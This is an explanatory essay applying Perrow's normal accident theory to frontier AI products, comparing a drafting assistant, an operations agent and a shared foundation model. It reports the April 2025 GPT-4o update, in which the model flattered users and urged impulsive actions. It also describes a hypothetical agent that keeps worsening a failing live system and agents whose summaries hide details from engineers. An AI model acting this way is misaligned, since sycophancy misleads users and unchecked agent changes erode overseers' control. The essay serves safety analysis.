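# Where frontier AI sits on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling

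## Perrow's two dimensions and his chart

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies keep having serious accidents even when competent people run them with care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999). He compared nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft, dams and ordinary organisations on two properties. Interactive complexity is how much parts of a system can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling is the absence of slack, delay or substitutes between parts, so that a failure in one quickly reaches the next. Perrow argued that a system with a lot of both will sooner or later have an accident that care cannot prevent, and he drew a chart with the two properties as its axes to show which systems have both.

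Perrow's chart did not include AI, but his later encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) listed software failures among the possible additions to his class of risky systems. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products that run on them, is also a natural candidate for that class.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory began in 1979, when he was asked for a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He had spent his career studying power in organisations, but he quickly decided that something other than power was at work there, as he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012).

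The plant had two loops of water. The primary loop ran through the reactor under high pressure and picked up its heat. It passed that heat to a secondary loop, where the water turned to steam and drove a turbine. The secondary loop therefore both powered the turbine and cooled the reactor.

The first failure came at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked some valves. The turbine shut down automatically after two seconds and the reactor after eight. Fission ended almost at once, but radioactive decay in the core still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before, and that heat had to be removed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but no water got through because someone had left a valve shut on each of their two lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would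 have shown the valves were closed.

Meanwhile the rising pressure in the primary loop had opened a relief valve, as it should. The valve should have closed again thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, which was the third failure. The fourth was a light on the control panel, which the plant had added after the same valve stuck during start-up testing. The light showed only whether the electrical command to open the valve was on, but the operators took it to show whether the valve was open. When the light went out, they concluded that the valve had closed. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the reactor's coolant escaped.

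The operators then made things worse by following their training. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the reactor vessel had no water-level gauge, because it was always full in normal operation. Staff inferred the level from the pressurizer, a separate tank that controls the pressure of the loop. With the valve open, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the reading rose while the reactor emptied. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. Two emergency pumps had started adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but within minutes an operator shut one off and cut the other to less than 100. Water no longer covered the core, and by Perrow's account over half of it melted.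 According to the NRC, the radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four if it had occurred alone. One small qualification is that the shut valves on the emergency lines, which an operator found and opened after eight minutes, made no real difference to the damage. They mattered because they took up the operators' attention while more than a hundred alarms were going off.

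The NRC lists personnel error among the causes of the accident, along with design faults and broken components, and the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. They also had a clue that the relief valve was open, because the drain pipe below it was far hotter than 200°F, the temperature at which one plant procedure told staff to suspect an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for a while, the pipe usually ran close to 200°F anyway, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. Perrow replies that the right action was obvious only afterwards. Even the designers had not foreseen that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings.

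### Component failure accidents and system accidents

Perrow sorted accidents into two classes by how their failures connect. Dick Piccard's 2011 review of *Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, quotes both definitions. In a component failure accident, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence", so the accident is preventable in principle. A system accident, or normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". If the damage stays within one part or one small unit, Perrow called the event an incident rather than an accident.

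Perrow called an accident normal only if "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. The label applies to the accident, not to the system it happened in. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a zirconium sheet tore loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The builders had added the sheet as a safety device, but it did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, although he regarded the reactor as both complex and tightly coupled. He also excluded the Challenger shuttle, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which he judged avoidable because people had made large mistakes. The utility at Fukushima later admitted that it had known of the tsunami danger and ignored it, so that accident did not qualify either.

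Engineers can't simply list the dangerous combinations of failures beforehand, partly because there are too many combinations to check, as SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian review of accident theories, points out. A standard analysis takes one component at a time and asks how it might fail, so an analyst studying a plant with 1,000 components has 1,000 cases to work through. The same plant has about 166 million possible sets of three failed components and about 41 billion sets of four. Almost all of those sets are harmless, and nothing distinguishes the few that are dangerous.

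Perrow admitted that "normal" was an odd word for such events. He meant that they are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. His estimates for nuclear power show how rare he thought they were. US plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He judged that one in ten described an accident and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year across the industry. As far as Piccard knows, accidents at US nuclear plants have hurt very few people, all of them workers there.

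Catastrophes are rarer still, because more has to go wrong. A toxic release becomes a catastrophe only if the wind carries it toward people nearby who have had no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential at American plants over 20 years, but the other conditions were not present in any of them.

### Eight marks of interactive complexity

Linear interactions, the opposite of complex ones, follow an expected sequence or are at least easy to see. A crane operator who notices the cable giving way above a boiler knows what will happen next, so Perrow counted this interaction as linear even though nobody planned it. Complex interactions are those that operators cannot see, have forgotten about, or cannot understand in time.

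Perrow insisted that the difference between linear and complex systems is a matter of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and Piccard puts the share at perhaps 99 percent in a safe system and 90 percent in an accident-prone one. A system can also be complicated without being complex in Perrow's sense. Building a fighter plane takes enormous skill and a great many parts, but Perrow called it linear because the work runs in a planned order.

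In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow listed eight features of complex systems, each with an opposite that characterizes linear systems. Most of the examples below come from his writing and from Piccard, and the feedback loop example comes from SINTEF.

| Mark of a complex system | Opposite in a linear system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Parts stand apart | Oil from a tanker's torn cargo tank seeps into the pump room next door |
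| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | An operator at the Rancho Seco reactor drops a light bulb into a control panel, and one short circuit disables several sensors |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems | A chemical plant heats one stage with waste heat from another, so trouble in either upsets both |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | The water that makes steam for a reactor's turbine must be very pure, and ordinary water will not do |
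| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | Automatic cooling offsets an overheating part and so hides the fault |
| Multiple interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls | At Three Mile Island the flow of emergency water affected both the pressurizer level and the cooling of the core |
| Indirect information | Direct information | The same operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a different tank |
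| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | A chemical plant's start-up procedure assumed that fuel pressure always governs a certain temperature; engineers learned after an accident that it does not |

The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how ordinary the steps of a system accident can be. The ship was going up the Mississippi when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts had put in the wrong place. The wreck happened to gash the hull where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the warmth and leaked through a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Trained firefighters later came aboard, opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated, believing that the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions actually came from three small, nominally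 empty gas tanks near the door. They had been stored there until the next exchange, and Perrow says in *Normal Accidents* that this was a sensible place to keep them.

Engineers usually guard against failure by adding backups, but backups also add common-mode connections. Perrow drew on an article by E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced potential common-mode failures to the complexity that designers add, often in the hope of preventing such failures. The misleading light at Three Mile Island and the zirconium sheet at Fermi both fit this pattern.

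### Six marks of tight coupling

Perrow took the word coupling from engineering. HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes him as saying that a tight coupling leaves "no slack or buffer or give between two items". He broke this down into six characteristics. In the table, the just-in-time factory and the oil platform are SINTEF's examples, and the university course and the dam are Piccard's.

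| Mark of tight coupling | Opposite in a loosely coupled system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | The process can wait | A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and cooling cannot wait until morning |
| Fixed sequences | The order can change | Students must pass the introductory course in their major before the advanced one |
| One method | Other methods exist | A hydroelectric dam has few other ways to operate, whereas a carmaker can switch materials or contract work out |
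| Little slack | Spare supplies, equipment and staff | A just-in-time factory holds hardly any stock, so one broken link in the supply chain can stop it |
| Buffers only if designed in | Buffers turn up by luck | A reactor has emergency coolant pumps because engineers planned for them years earlier |
| Substitutes only if designed in | Substitutes turn up by luck | During a gas blow-out under the Snorre A platform the crew needed more drilling mud, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas |

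The last two marks concern recovery, and much of the theory depends on them. People in a loosely coupled system can improvise by borrowing a machine, calling in a colleague or postponing the job, while people in a tightly coupled one are mostly limited to the remedies its designers planned. Perrow allowed for exceptions. At Three Mile Island, the staff used two pumps that were not designed to cool a core, and although one soon broke down, the other ran for days. He also saw a danger in loosely coupled systems, where designers count on luck for a safety margin and leave out quite obvious protections.

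### The four quadrants

The chart puts interactions on the horizontal axis, from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling on the vertical axis, from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Perrow placed about two dozen activities on it.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

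A nuclear plant is in the top right corner of the chart and has nearly every trait listed in both tables. Unexpected interactions confuse its operators, and events move too fast for them to work out what is happening.

A dam is just as tightly coupled, since a failure in one part causes others to fail and nobody can pause the process. But engineers can understand what is happening, even when they can't stop it. Perrow classes a dam failure as a component failure.

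Perrow rated universities as highly complex, even though they have little dangerous machinery, because teaching, research and administration affect each other in ways that nobody designs. Universities even value some of these interactions. Loose coupling protects them, since another teacher can take a class, the dean can reverse a bad decision next term, and students can reach a degree by many routes. Most manufacturing is low in both complexity and coupling. A breakdown halfway down a production line will not combine in a baffling way with one near the end, and there are usually other ways to make the product.

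Perrow doubted that better management could make systems in the top right corner safe, mainly because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. Tightly coupled systems need central control because responses have to be fast and coordinated. Complex systems need decentralised control because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults, and they need the freedom to act on what they find. A dam can be run centrally, a university can be decentralised, and a factory can work either way. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of control at the same time, which Perrow thought was difficult and perhaps impossible for an organisation to provide, though other researchers dispute this.

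Systems can move on the chart. Air traffic control is less complex and less tightly coupled than it once was, because separation rules and narrow air lanes put some slack between aircraft. Perrow believed that almost all systems that started in the dangerous corner had become more linear or more loosely coupled over time.

Perrow placed each system on the chart by judgment. Neither axis has a unit, and no formula turns the fourteen marks into a position. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, repeats a standing criticism that the theory offers no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling, and tries to supply some for software. One of the proposed measures counts the independent paths through a diagram of how a system's variables depend on each other. A simple chain scores one, and a small branching diagram scores five. Most people who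 use the chart still rely on judgment, as Perrow did. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on a US patient-safety website, describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled as well, and gives no number for either claim.

Informed people can also disagree about the same installation. The planners of the work on the Snorre A well considered the well somewhat complex and the job not especially complex. The crew then lost control of the well and had to diagnose the problem from hints such as pressure that failed to rise. SINTEF concludes that a system that seems moderately complex can become far more complex once things start to go wrong. A system's position on the chart is therefore an informed opinion about that system in a particular state, and a small difference in position doesn't justify ranking one system above another.

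The chart's other limit is that it shows how prone a system is to system accidents, but not how much harm its accidents could do. Three Mile Island was a system accident and caused no detectable injuries. Bhopal, which Perrow counted as a preventable failure, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures. A dam failure can flood a valley even though dams are on the safer left side of the chart, and universities mostly produce confusion despite being on the complex side. Perrow used the term "catastrophic potential" for the harm a system's worst accidents could do, above all to people who neither run nor use it. He drew a second chart to weigh that potential against the cost of doing without the system.

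### Three terms from AI

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many products then use. The same model may power a customer-service chat, a coding assistant and a tool for summarising contracts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, general-purpose AI. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes general-purpose AI as models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

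An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on what they return. An agent handling a complaint about a missing parcel might look up the order, check the courier's records, decide that the parcel is lost and issue a refund.

A tool call is one of those requests. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as an order number. Ordinary software reads that text, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Some tool calls only fetch information. Others change something outside the model, such as a bank balance or a live website, so a mistake in the model's output affects somebody else's system.

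## Choosing what to place on the chart

Perrow's chart divides aviation into aircraft, which he rated complex and tightly coupled, and airways, which he put near the centre. The chart in *Accidents, Normal* also lists "military early warning" separately from "military adventures". AI is at least as broad a label as aviation, and it has no single position either. The same model may suggest wording for a letter in one product and change a company's live website in another, where a mistake can do damage before anyone notices it.

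Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex. A system's rating therefore depends on which interactions an analyst counts, which in turn depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary.

### Perrow's four levels

Perrow divided a system into four levels, which Piccard's review illustrates with a nuclear plant. A part is a single item such as a valve or a meter. A unit is a group of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. A subsystem combines several units. The secondary cooling loop, for example, includes the steam generator, pumps, pipes and equipment that purifies the water. The system is the whole plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems.

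Perrow reserved the word "accident" for damage or disruption to a subsystem or the whole system. Anything smaller was an incident, even if the staff had to shut the plant down. Designers often put safety devices, such as spare pumps and valves, at the boundary between units and subsystems, so whether an incident becomes an accident often depends on those devices.

People can appear at different levels. A reactor operator counts as a subsystem and a miner as a part, while residents downwind of a plant are outside the system even though an accident may hurt them. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a discussion of an aviation example, treats the interface between two parts as a part too. This is useful for AI because the software that turns a model's text into a database command can fail while the model and the database both work.

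Perrow also moved the outer boundary when he had a different question. He treated the nuclear fuel cycle, from prospecting for uranium to storing the waste, as a system. An accident at a reprocessing plant is outside the reactor's boundary but inside the fuel cycle's.

### Three candidates

Three systems, a drafting assistant, an operations agent and a shared model, cover much of the range of AI deployment.

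The drafting assistant writes text for an office worker. She asks for a letter to a customer, reads the draft, corrects it and sends it herself. The model has no tools, so its draft has no effect until she uses it.

The operations agent works for an online retailer. It edits the website's code, deploys the new version and changes entries in the order database. Engineers set its tasks and can stop it, but they do not read every change before it takes effect.

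The shared model is a foundation model that thousands of products use at once. The drafting assistant and the operations agent are invented examples, but both could run on such a model, as many real products do.

| | Drafting assistant | Operations agent | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | The model, the writing software, the worker and the office's rules for checking letters | The model, its tools, the website code, the order database and the engineers | The model, its provider's servers and every product that depends on it |
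| Outside | Customers who receive letters | Customers, banks and couriers | People who use the products |
| An incident | The worker deletes a wrong date from a draft | An automatic test rejects faulty code | One product stops working |
| An accident | Staff overlook the same wrong refund terms in hundreds of letters, and the office has to stop and correct them | Faulty code goes live and the shop cannot take orders | A change to the model breaks products in many industries |

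The same event can be an accident in one column and an incident in another. Suppose a fault at the model's provider makes the retailer's agent corrupt a day of orders, and none of the provider's other customers notice anything. This is an accident for the retailer but only an incident for the shared model, whose boundary includes thousands of products. Anyone who compares the chart with a list of real failures has to specify which system each failure happened in.

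To check that a boundary hasn't left something out, an analyst can use Perrow's list of six kinds of component: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. For the operations agent, design includes the permissions the retailer gave it, and equipment includes the model and the servers. Procedures include the agent's written instructions and the rules for releasing code. The engineers are the operators. Supplies include the order data and any new model version the provider sends out, and the environment includes customers, banks and attackers. Perrow considered the environment a source of complex interactions in even the most linear system, because it affects many parts at once. An analyst who leaves out the provider and the environment will probably rate the agent as safer than it is.

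An analyst could also place the companies that develop AI on the chart. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes this approach, tracing catastrophic failure to organisations under commercial and political pressure. Normalization of deviance is a gradual drift in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the practice as normal. The concept comes from a study of the Challenger disaster, which Perrow classed as avoidable. He thought the purest system accidents happen without production pressure, although he agreed that such pressure creates more small failures that can interact. Drift inside AI companies may well be a serious danger, but it is mostly a different danger from the one his chart describes. The chart also puts research and development firms in the complex but loosely coupled corner, and an analyst could not infer from a laboratory's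 position where its products belong.

### Where earlier authors placed AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, placed networks of sensors, AI algorithms and human operators in the chart's complex, tightly coupled corner. He considered them complex because engineers cannot prove how a machine-learning model will behave or test it in every situation it will meet. When something goes wrong, they may not know whether a sensor, biased training data or an attack caused it. They may also fail to recognise a near miss and learn from it, since nobody is sure what one would look like.

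Maas considered many AI applications tightly coupled because they make and carry out decisions so quickly, arguably faster than earlier systems such as nuclear reactors. His examples were high-frequency trading, cyberspace and the battlefield. He concluded that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

One of his weaker pieces of evidence is an estimate that commercial software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. This suggests that component failures will be common, but it is little evidence of whether they will interact. His argument about tracing errors is closer to Perrow's idea of complexity, because it concerns what operators can work out in time.

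Maas also made an exception for systems whose decisions were less tightly coupled to irreversible physical outcomes, which he thought might be less prone to normal accidents. An algorithm that advises on criminal sentences may be badly biased, but courts and prisons act on its advice slowly, which gives people time to notice errors or test the results statistically. He added that this was true "for now". He did not think a human in the loop was enough by itself, because operators can get used to approving whatever a machine proposes. His example was the Patriot air defences that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War.

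*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) deals with the boundary problem most directly. It includes a guide for rating a particular AI application and quotes Perrow's remark that one could "argue interminably over the dividing line" between part, unit and subsystem. Its solution is to repeat the analysis with different dividing lines.

An analyst using the guide first lists targets, the things the AI's output can affect. In a chemical plant, the target might be an electrical signal, the valve it moves, the flow through the valve or a reaction downstream. For each target, the analyst estimates the worst damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI. The analyst then rates coupling and complexity and looks up the system accident risk in a table. Linear interactions with low coupling give a low risk, and complex interactions with high coupling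 give the highest. The analyst uses a second table to estimate how much damage an accident could do and how far from the system its victims might be. This table combines the energy in the system with the gap between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it.

The guide also covers whether people could step in before an incident becomes an accident. The analyst records the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how often someone checks it, and how easily an operator could correct a failure. These questions overlap with Perrow's criteria but are easier to answer about a particular product.

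Williams and Yampolskiy applied the guide to a Roomba robot vacuum, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay and HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They rated HAL's system accident risk as high for controlling life support but low for navigation, because a spacecraft's crew can plan its manoeuvres well in advance. They rated the Roomba medium for its movement around a house and low for its effect on the floor's cleanliness. The same AI therefore has several ratings, even within one house or spacecraft.

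The other results show how much judgment the guide still requires. Tay's tweets received the top rating, "catastrophic", although the worst damage Williams and Yampolskiy listed was to Microsoft's reputation. The label is misleading because that table covers only coupling and complexity, not harm. For the Roomba, they estimated a maximum loss of a few hundred dollars, having considered furniture, stairs and very small pets but not a person lying in the robot's path. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor; paramedics had to free her.

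In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) added two points for AI to a simplified version of the chart. They placed "Current AI" on the complex but loosely coupled side, with universities, and "Future AI Models" in the complex and tightly coupled corner, with nuclear plants.

Their argument for complexity began with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Parameter count measures size, which Perrow did not count as complexity. Their example of machine translation is better. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the output of each one before an error spread. A single neural network now does the whole job, so developers no longer have those intermediate outputs to check.

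On coupling, they wrote that "Few systems pipe models together", but immediately added that many language applications were already pipelines of separate models that passed errors from one to the next. Later they described Amazon's Alexa as tightly coupled to its speech recognition and to outside services such as credit cards, and mentioned children who had ordered toys without their parents' knowledge. So they rated the model alone as loosely coupled and a product that could spend money as tightly coupled.

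Bianchi and colleagues added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, and called the result ACCI. Availability means how easily people can obtain and run a technology. Few organisations can build a reactor, but anyone with basic programming skills could create an app for a voice assistant, so failures can start in many more places. Incompleteness means that AI systems usually work only up to a certain level of performance and may fail on data unlike the data they learned from. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 percent of the time depends on what happens the rest of the time.

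Availability and incompleteness both affect risk, but neither changes a system's position on the chart. Availability puts more systems in use, which creates more chances for an accident. Incompleteness causes more component failures. Those extra failures mostly stay separate and minor in a linear, loosely coupled system, but in a complex, tightly coupled one they can combine into a system accident. It makes sense to record both factors next to a system's placement without changing the axes. The essay also used a single sentence to rule out abandoning AI.

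*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) draws on this field more broadly. Its reading list for safety engineering includes *Normal Accidents*, and the chapter separates component failure models of accidents from systemic ones, which is close to Perrow's own division. An earlier chapter discusses why accidents are hard to avoid under the heading of organisational risks, and Hendrycks stresses in the introduction that AI developers need a strong safety culture. The book focuses on the organisation around the technology, so it is more useful for deciding what to include in a system's boundary than for placing the system on the chart.

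### How much of the disagreement is about boundaries

In 2018 Maas called AI tightly coupled, and in 2023 Bianchi and colleagues called it loosely coupled. Most of the contradiction arises because they were rating different things, which the table lists.

| Source | What they rated | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas | AI in fast or competitive settings, such as automated trading | Complex | Tight |
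| Maas | AI that advises slow-moving institutions, such as courts | Opaque | Looser |
| Bianchi and colleagues | AI models in general, as of early 2023 | Complex | Loose |
| Bianchi and colleagues | A voice assistant with access to a credit card | Not rated separately | Tight |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | A chatbot that posts tweets without review | Complex | Tight |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | A robot vacuum's effect on how clean a floor is | Linear | Loose |

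They all treat coupling as tighter when an AI's output takes effect quickly and directly, and looser when people have time to consider it. By that standard, the drafting assistant would probably sit lower on the chart than the operations agent in all of them. The shared model doesn't fit any row, because each row describes one application or a general type of model. Perrow comes closest to covering it when he comments that an organisational "field" (many organisations with a stake in the same matter) can have a system accident just as one organisation can.

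Analysts can still disagree after stating their boundaries. Maas treats the opacity of a neural network as complexity, as do Bianchi and colleagues. But Perrow defined complexity by how parts interact, so an analyst who treats the whole model as one part could call it a poorly understood component in an otherwise simple system. Whether to treat the model as one part matters most for the drafting assistant, because its boundary contains little besides the model.

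Experts also disagreed about older technologies. Some researchers used US air traffic control as an example of a complex, tightly coupled system that rarely has accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson replied in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the system is neither, because its designers separated aircraft and divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact.

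Recent work on AI usually treats the system as more than the model. *The International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), includes hardware, software, organisational structures and human factors in system safety for general-purpose AI. *The Missing Variable* (2025) classes AI that supports human decisions as a complex socio-technical system, because the system also includes its operators and the organisation that deployed it. That class would include the drafting assistant. However, the paper defines complexity as many interconnected components with feedback loops. This is a looser test than Perrow's, so the label alone does not put the assistant on the right-hand side of his chart.

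The biggest change since 2023 is in what developers connect to models. A newsletter item about *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, an essay by Bianchi and colleagues, described AI as loosely coupled "until recently", when OpenAI began to support plugins, which let its chatbot use outside services. Two years later, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) examined groups of interacting agents. It offers a notation for drawing how AI, ordinary software and people connect, and distinguishes unintended behaviour within a group of agents from behaviour that affects other systems or society.

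Bianchi and colleagues expected AI to become tightly coupled when different AI systems began to interact directly. The operations agent already fits much of that description, since its output changes a live website and a database that other software relies on. The point they plotted for "Current AI" still suits the drafting assistant. Since 2023, AI has therefore spread out across the chart more than it has moved as a whole.

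## Rating interactive complexity in products built on a foundation model

The horizontal axis of Perrow's chart is easy to misread for AI, because a large model is so obviously complicated.

### Size, opacity and interaction

Interactive complexity depends on unplanned interactions between components, and the usual rating error is to count the components instead. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, for instance, calls modern AI systems complex because common language models have billions to trillions of parameters. But Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that unanticipated interactions are unlikely in a system whose many parts are arranged linearly. He also considered the jet engine more linear than the piston engine.

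Counting parameters can overstate or understate a product's interactive complexity. If the office with the drafting assistant switched to a model with ten times as many parameters, it would add no links between its parts. Connecting a small model to the retailer's order database would create several new links, even though it would add hardly any parameters.

Interactive complexity, as *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* explains it, concerns the interfaces between parts. Some analysts start instead from the model being a "black box", meaning that nobody can fully explain how it arrives at its output. That opacity counts toward two of Perrow's eight marks, limited understanding and indirect information, but it describes the inside of one part. Few drivers could explain what happens inside a gearbox, which rarely matters because a gearbox responds to a few known inputs in a few known ways.

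Any piece of text in a language model's input can change how the model handles the rest. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The length limits had made the code worse in combination with other changes to the instructions.

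Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to treating a foundation model as a single component. They argue that this packs many components, inputs and human decisions into one box without reducing the number of interactions. They add that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so good benchmark scores for a model don't establish that a product is safe.

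This reply to the gearbox comparison is right, but it doesn't show that every AI product is interactively complex. A model that can react to any text creates unplanned interactions only among the texts that reach it, and those interactions matter only as much as its output does. Which texts reach the model and how much its output matters depend on the product, so an analyst has to examine each one.

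### Evidence for each mark

**Proximity.** Proximity is physical on a ship, and the equivalent for a language model is the context window, the text the model takes in at one time. Developer instructions, a customer's message and a database entry can end up side by side there. An analyst can list every source that contributes text and everyone who can write to it, then plant odd sentences in one source and check whether the model handles the others differently. The drafting assistant takes in the worker's request and perhaps a customer's letter. The operations agent takes in code, error messages and order records, and customers write part of the order records.

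Engineers can find **common-mode connections** by disabling one component at a time in a test copy of the system and counting the functions that are impaired. If the retailer used the same model to write code and to review it, one weakness in the model could affect both jobs.

**Interconnected subsystems.** Outage records are better evidence of interconnection than design diagrams, which show only the connections somebody planned. A rater can use them to measure how often a change in one part of the product broke another part that nobody had listed as connected to it.

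**Limited substitutions.** A team can replay saved tasks with a different model and compare the results. Anthropic noted that each of its models behaves slightly differently and that it spends time before every release adjusting its products to the new model. Replacing a model therefore takes work, even when the same company makes both models. The office worker has an easier substitute, since she can write the letter herself.

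Agents have **feedback loops** by design, because they act on the results of their own earlier actions. An analyst can plant a small error early in a task and see whether later steps correct, hide or enlarge it. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a blog post of August 2026, forecasts how such a loop could go wrong. In its scenario, an agent tries to repair a failing live system, makes it worse and keeps trying. The people who step in then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has done since, possibly while the agent is still making changes.

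**Multiple interacting controls.** The controls on an AI product include its written instructions, its permissions, the setting for how long the model reasons and the automatic checks on its output. Changing them one at a time shows what each does alone, but finding out whether they interact requires testing combinations. Ten controls make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

**Indirect information.** The analyst compares the information operators see with what it describes, for example by checking a sample of an agent's summaries against the original logs. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, describes plausible hypothetical scenarios for software teams. In one, an agent summarises logs during an outage and leaves out the odd detail that an experienced engineer would have noticed. Newer engineers have never worked without the agent and know the state of the system only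 through its summaries. In another, staff let a model draft messages to customers, see no serious mistakes for a while and begin to edit less carefully, until a message contains a promise the company can't keep. The second scenario applies directly to the drafting assistant.

**Limited understanding.** A team can test how well it understands its product by writing down what it expects a planned change to do and scoring the predictions afterwards. A team that is often surprised has limited understanding of its system, however much it knows about neural networks.

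Nobody can run these tests on two invented products, so the ratings below are judgments from their descriptions.

| Mark | Drafting assistant | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Low: a few sources of text, all visible to the worker | High: instructions, code and customers' text share one input |
| Common-mode connections | Low: the worker checks drafts without the model | Medium: one model handles both code and orders, but the automatic tests run without it |
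| Interconnected subsystems | Low: a draft affects nothing until the worker sends it | High: the website and the database depend on each other, and the agent changes both |
| Limited substitutions | Low: the worker can write the letter | Medium: engineers can do the work, but another model may follow the same instructions differently |
| Feedback loops | Low: each letter starts afresh | High: the agent acts on the results of its earlier changes |
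| Multiple interacting controls | Low: one set of instructions and a few settings | High: instructions, permissions, tests and release rules all bear on the same change |
| Indirect information | Medium: the worker sees the text, but not whether its facts are correct | High: engineers rely on logs and on the agent's summaries |
| Limited understanding | Medium: the model is opaque, but its mistakes are on the page | High: a surprise may come from the model, the shop's software or both |

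The drafting assistant belongs somewhat left of centre on the chart, and the operations agent belongs well to the right. The ratings are too imprecise to add up. Bianchi and colleagues plotted "Current AI" beside universities, but by these ratings the assistant is much less complex than a university, though just as loosely coupled.

Small changes to the assistant would move it to the right on Perrow's chart. If the office let it search all past correspondence, text the worker had never seen could influence a letter. If it also used old drafts as patterns for new ones, a mistake in one letter could recur in later ones.

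### The GPT-4o update

Both products also depend on a company that trains the model and sometimes changes it, and those changes can interact before any customer is involved. In one well-documented example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

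OpenAI trains its models partly by having them respond to prompts and rating the responses with several reward signals. Training makes highly rated responses more likely, so the signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

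Each change had looked beneficial by itself, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, which probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

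Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI decided to release it because of the users' reactions.

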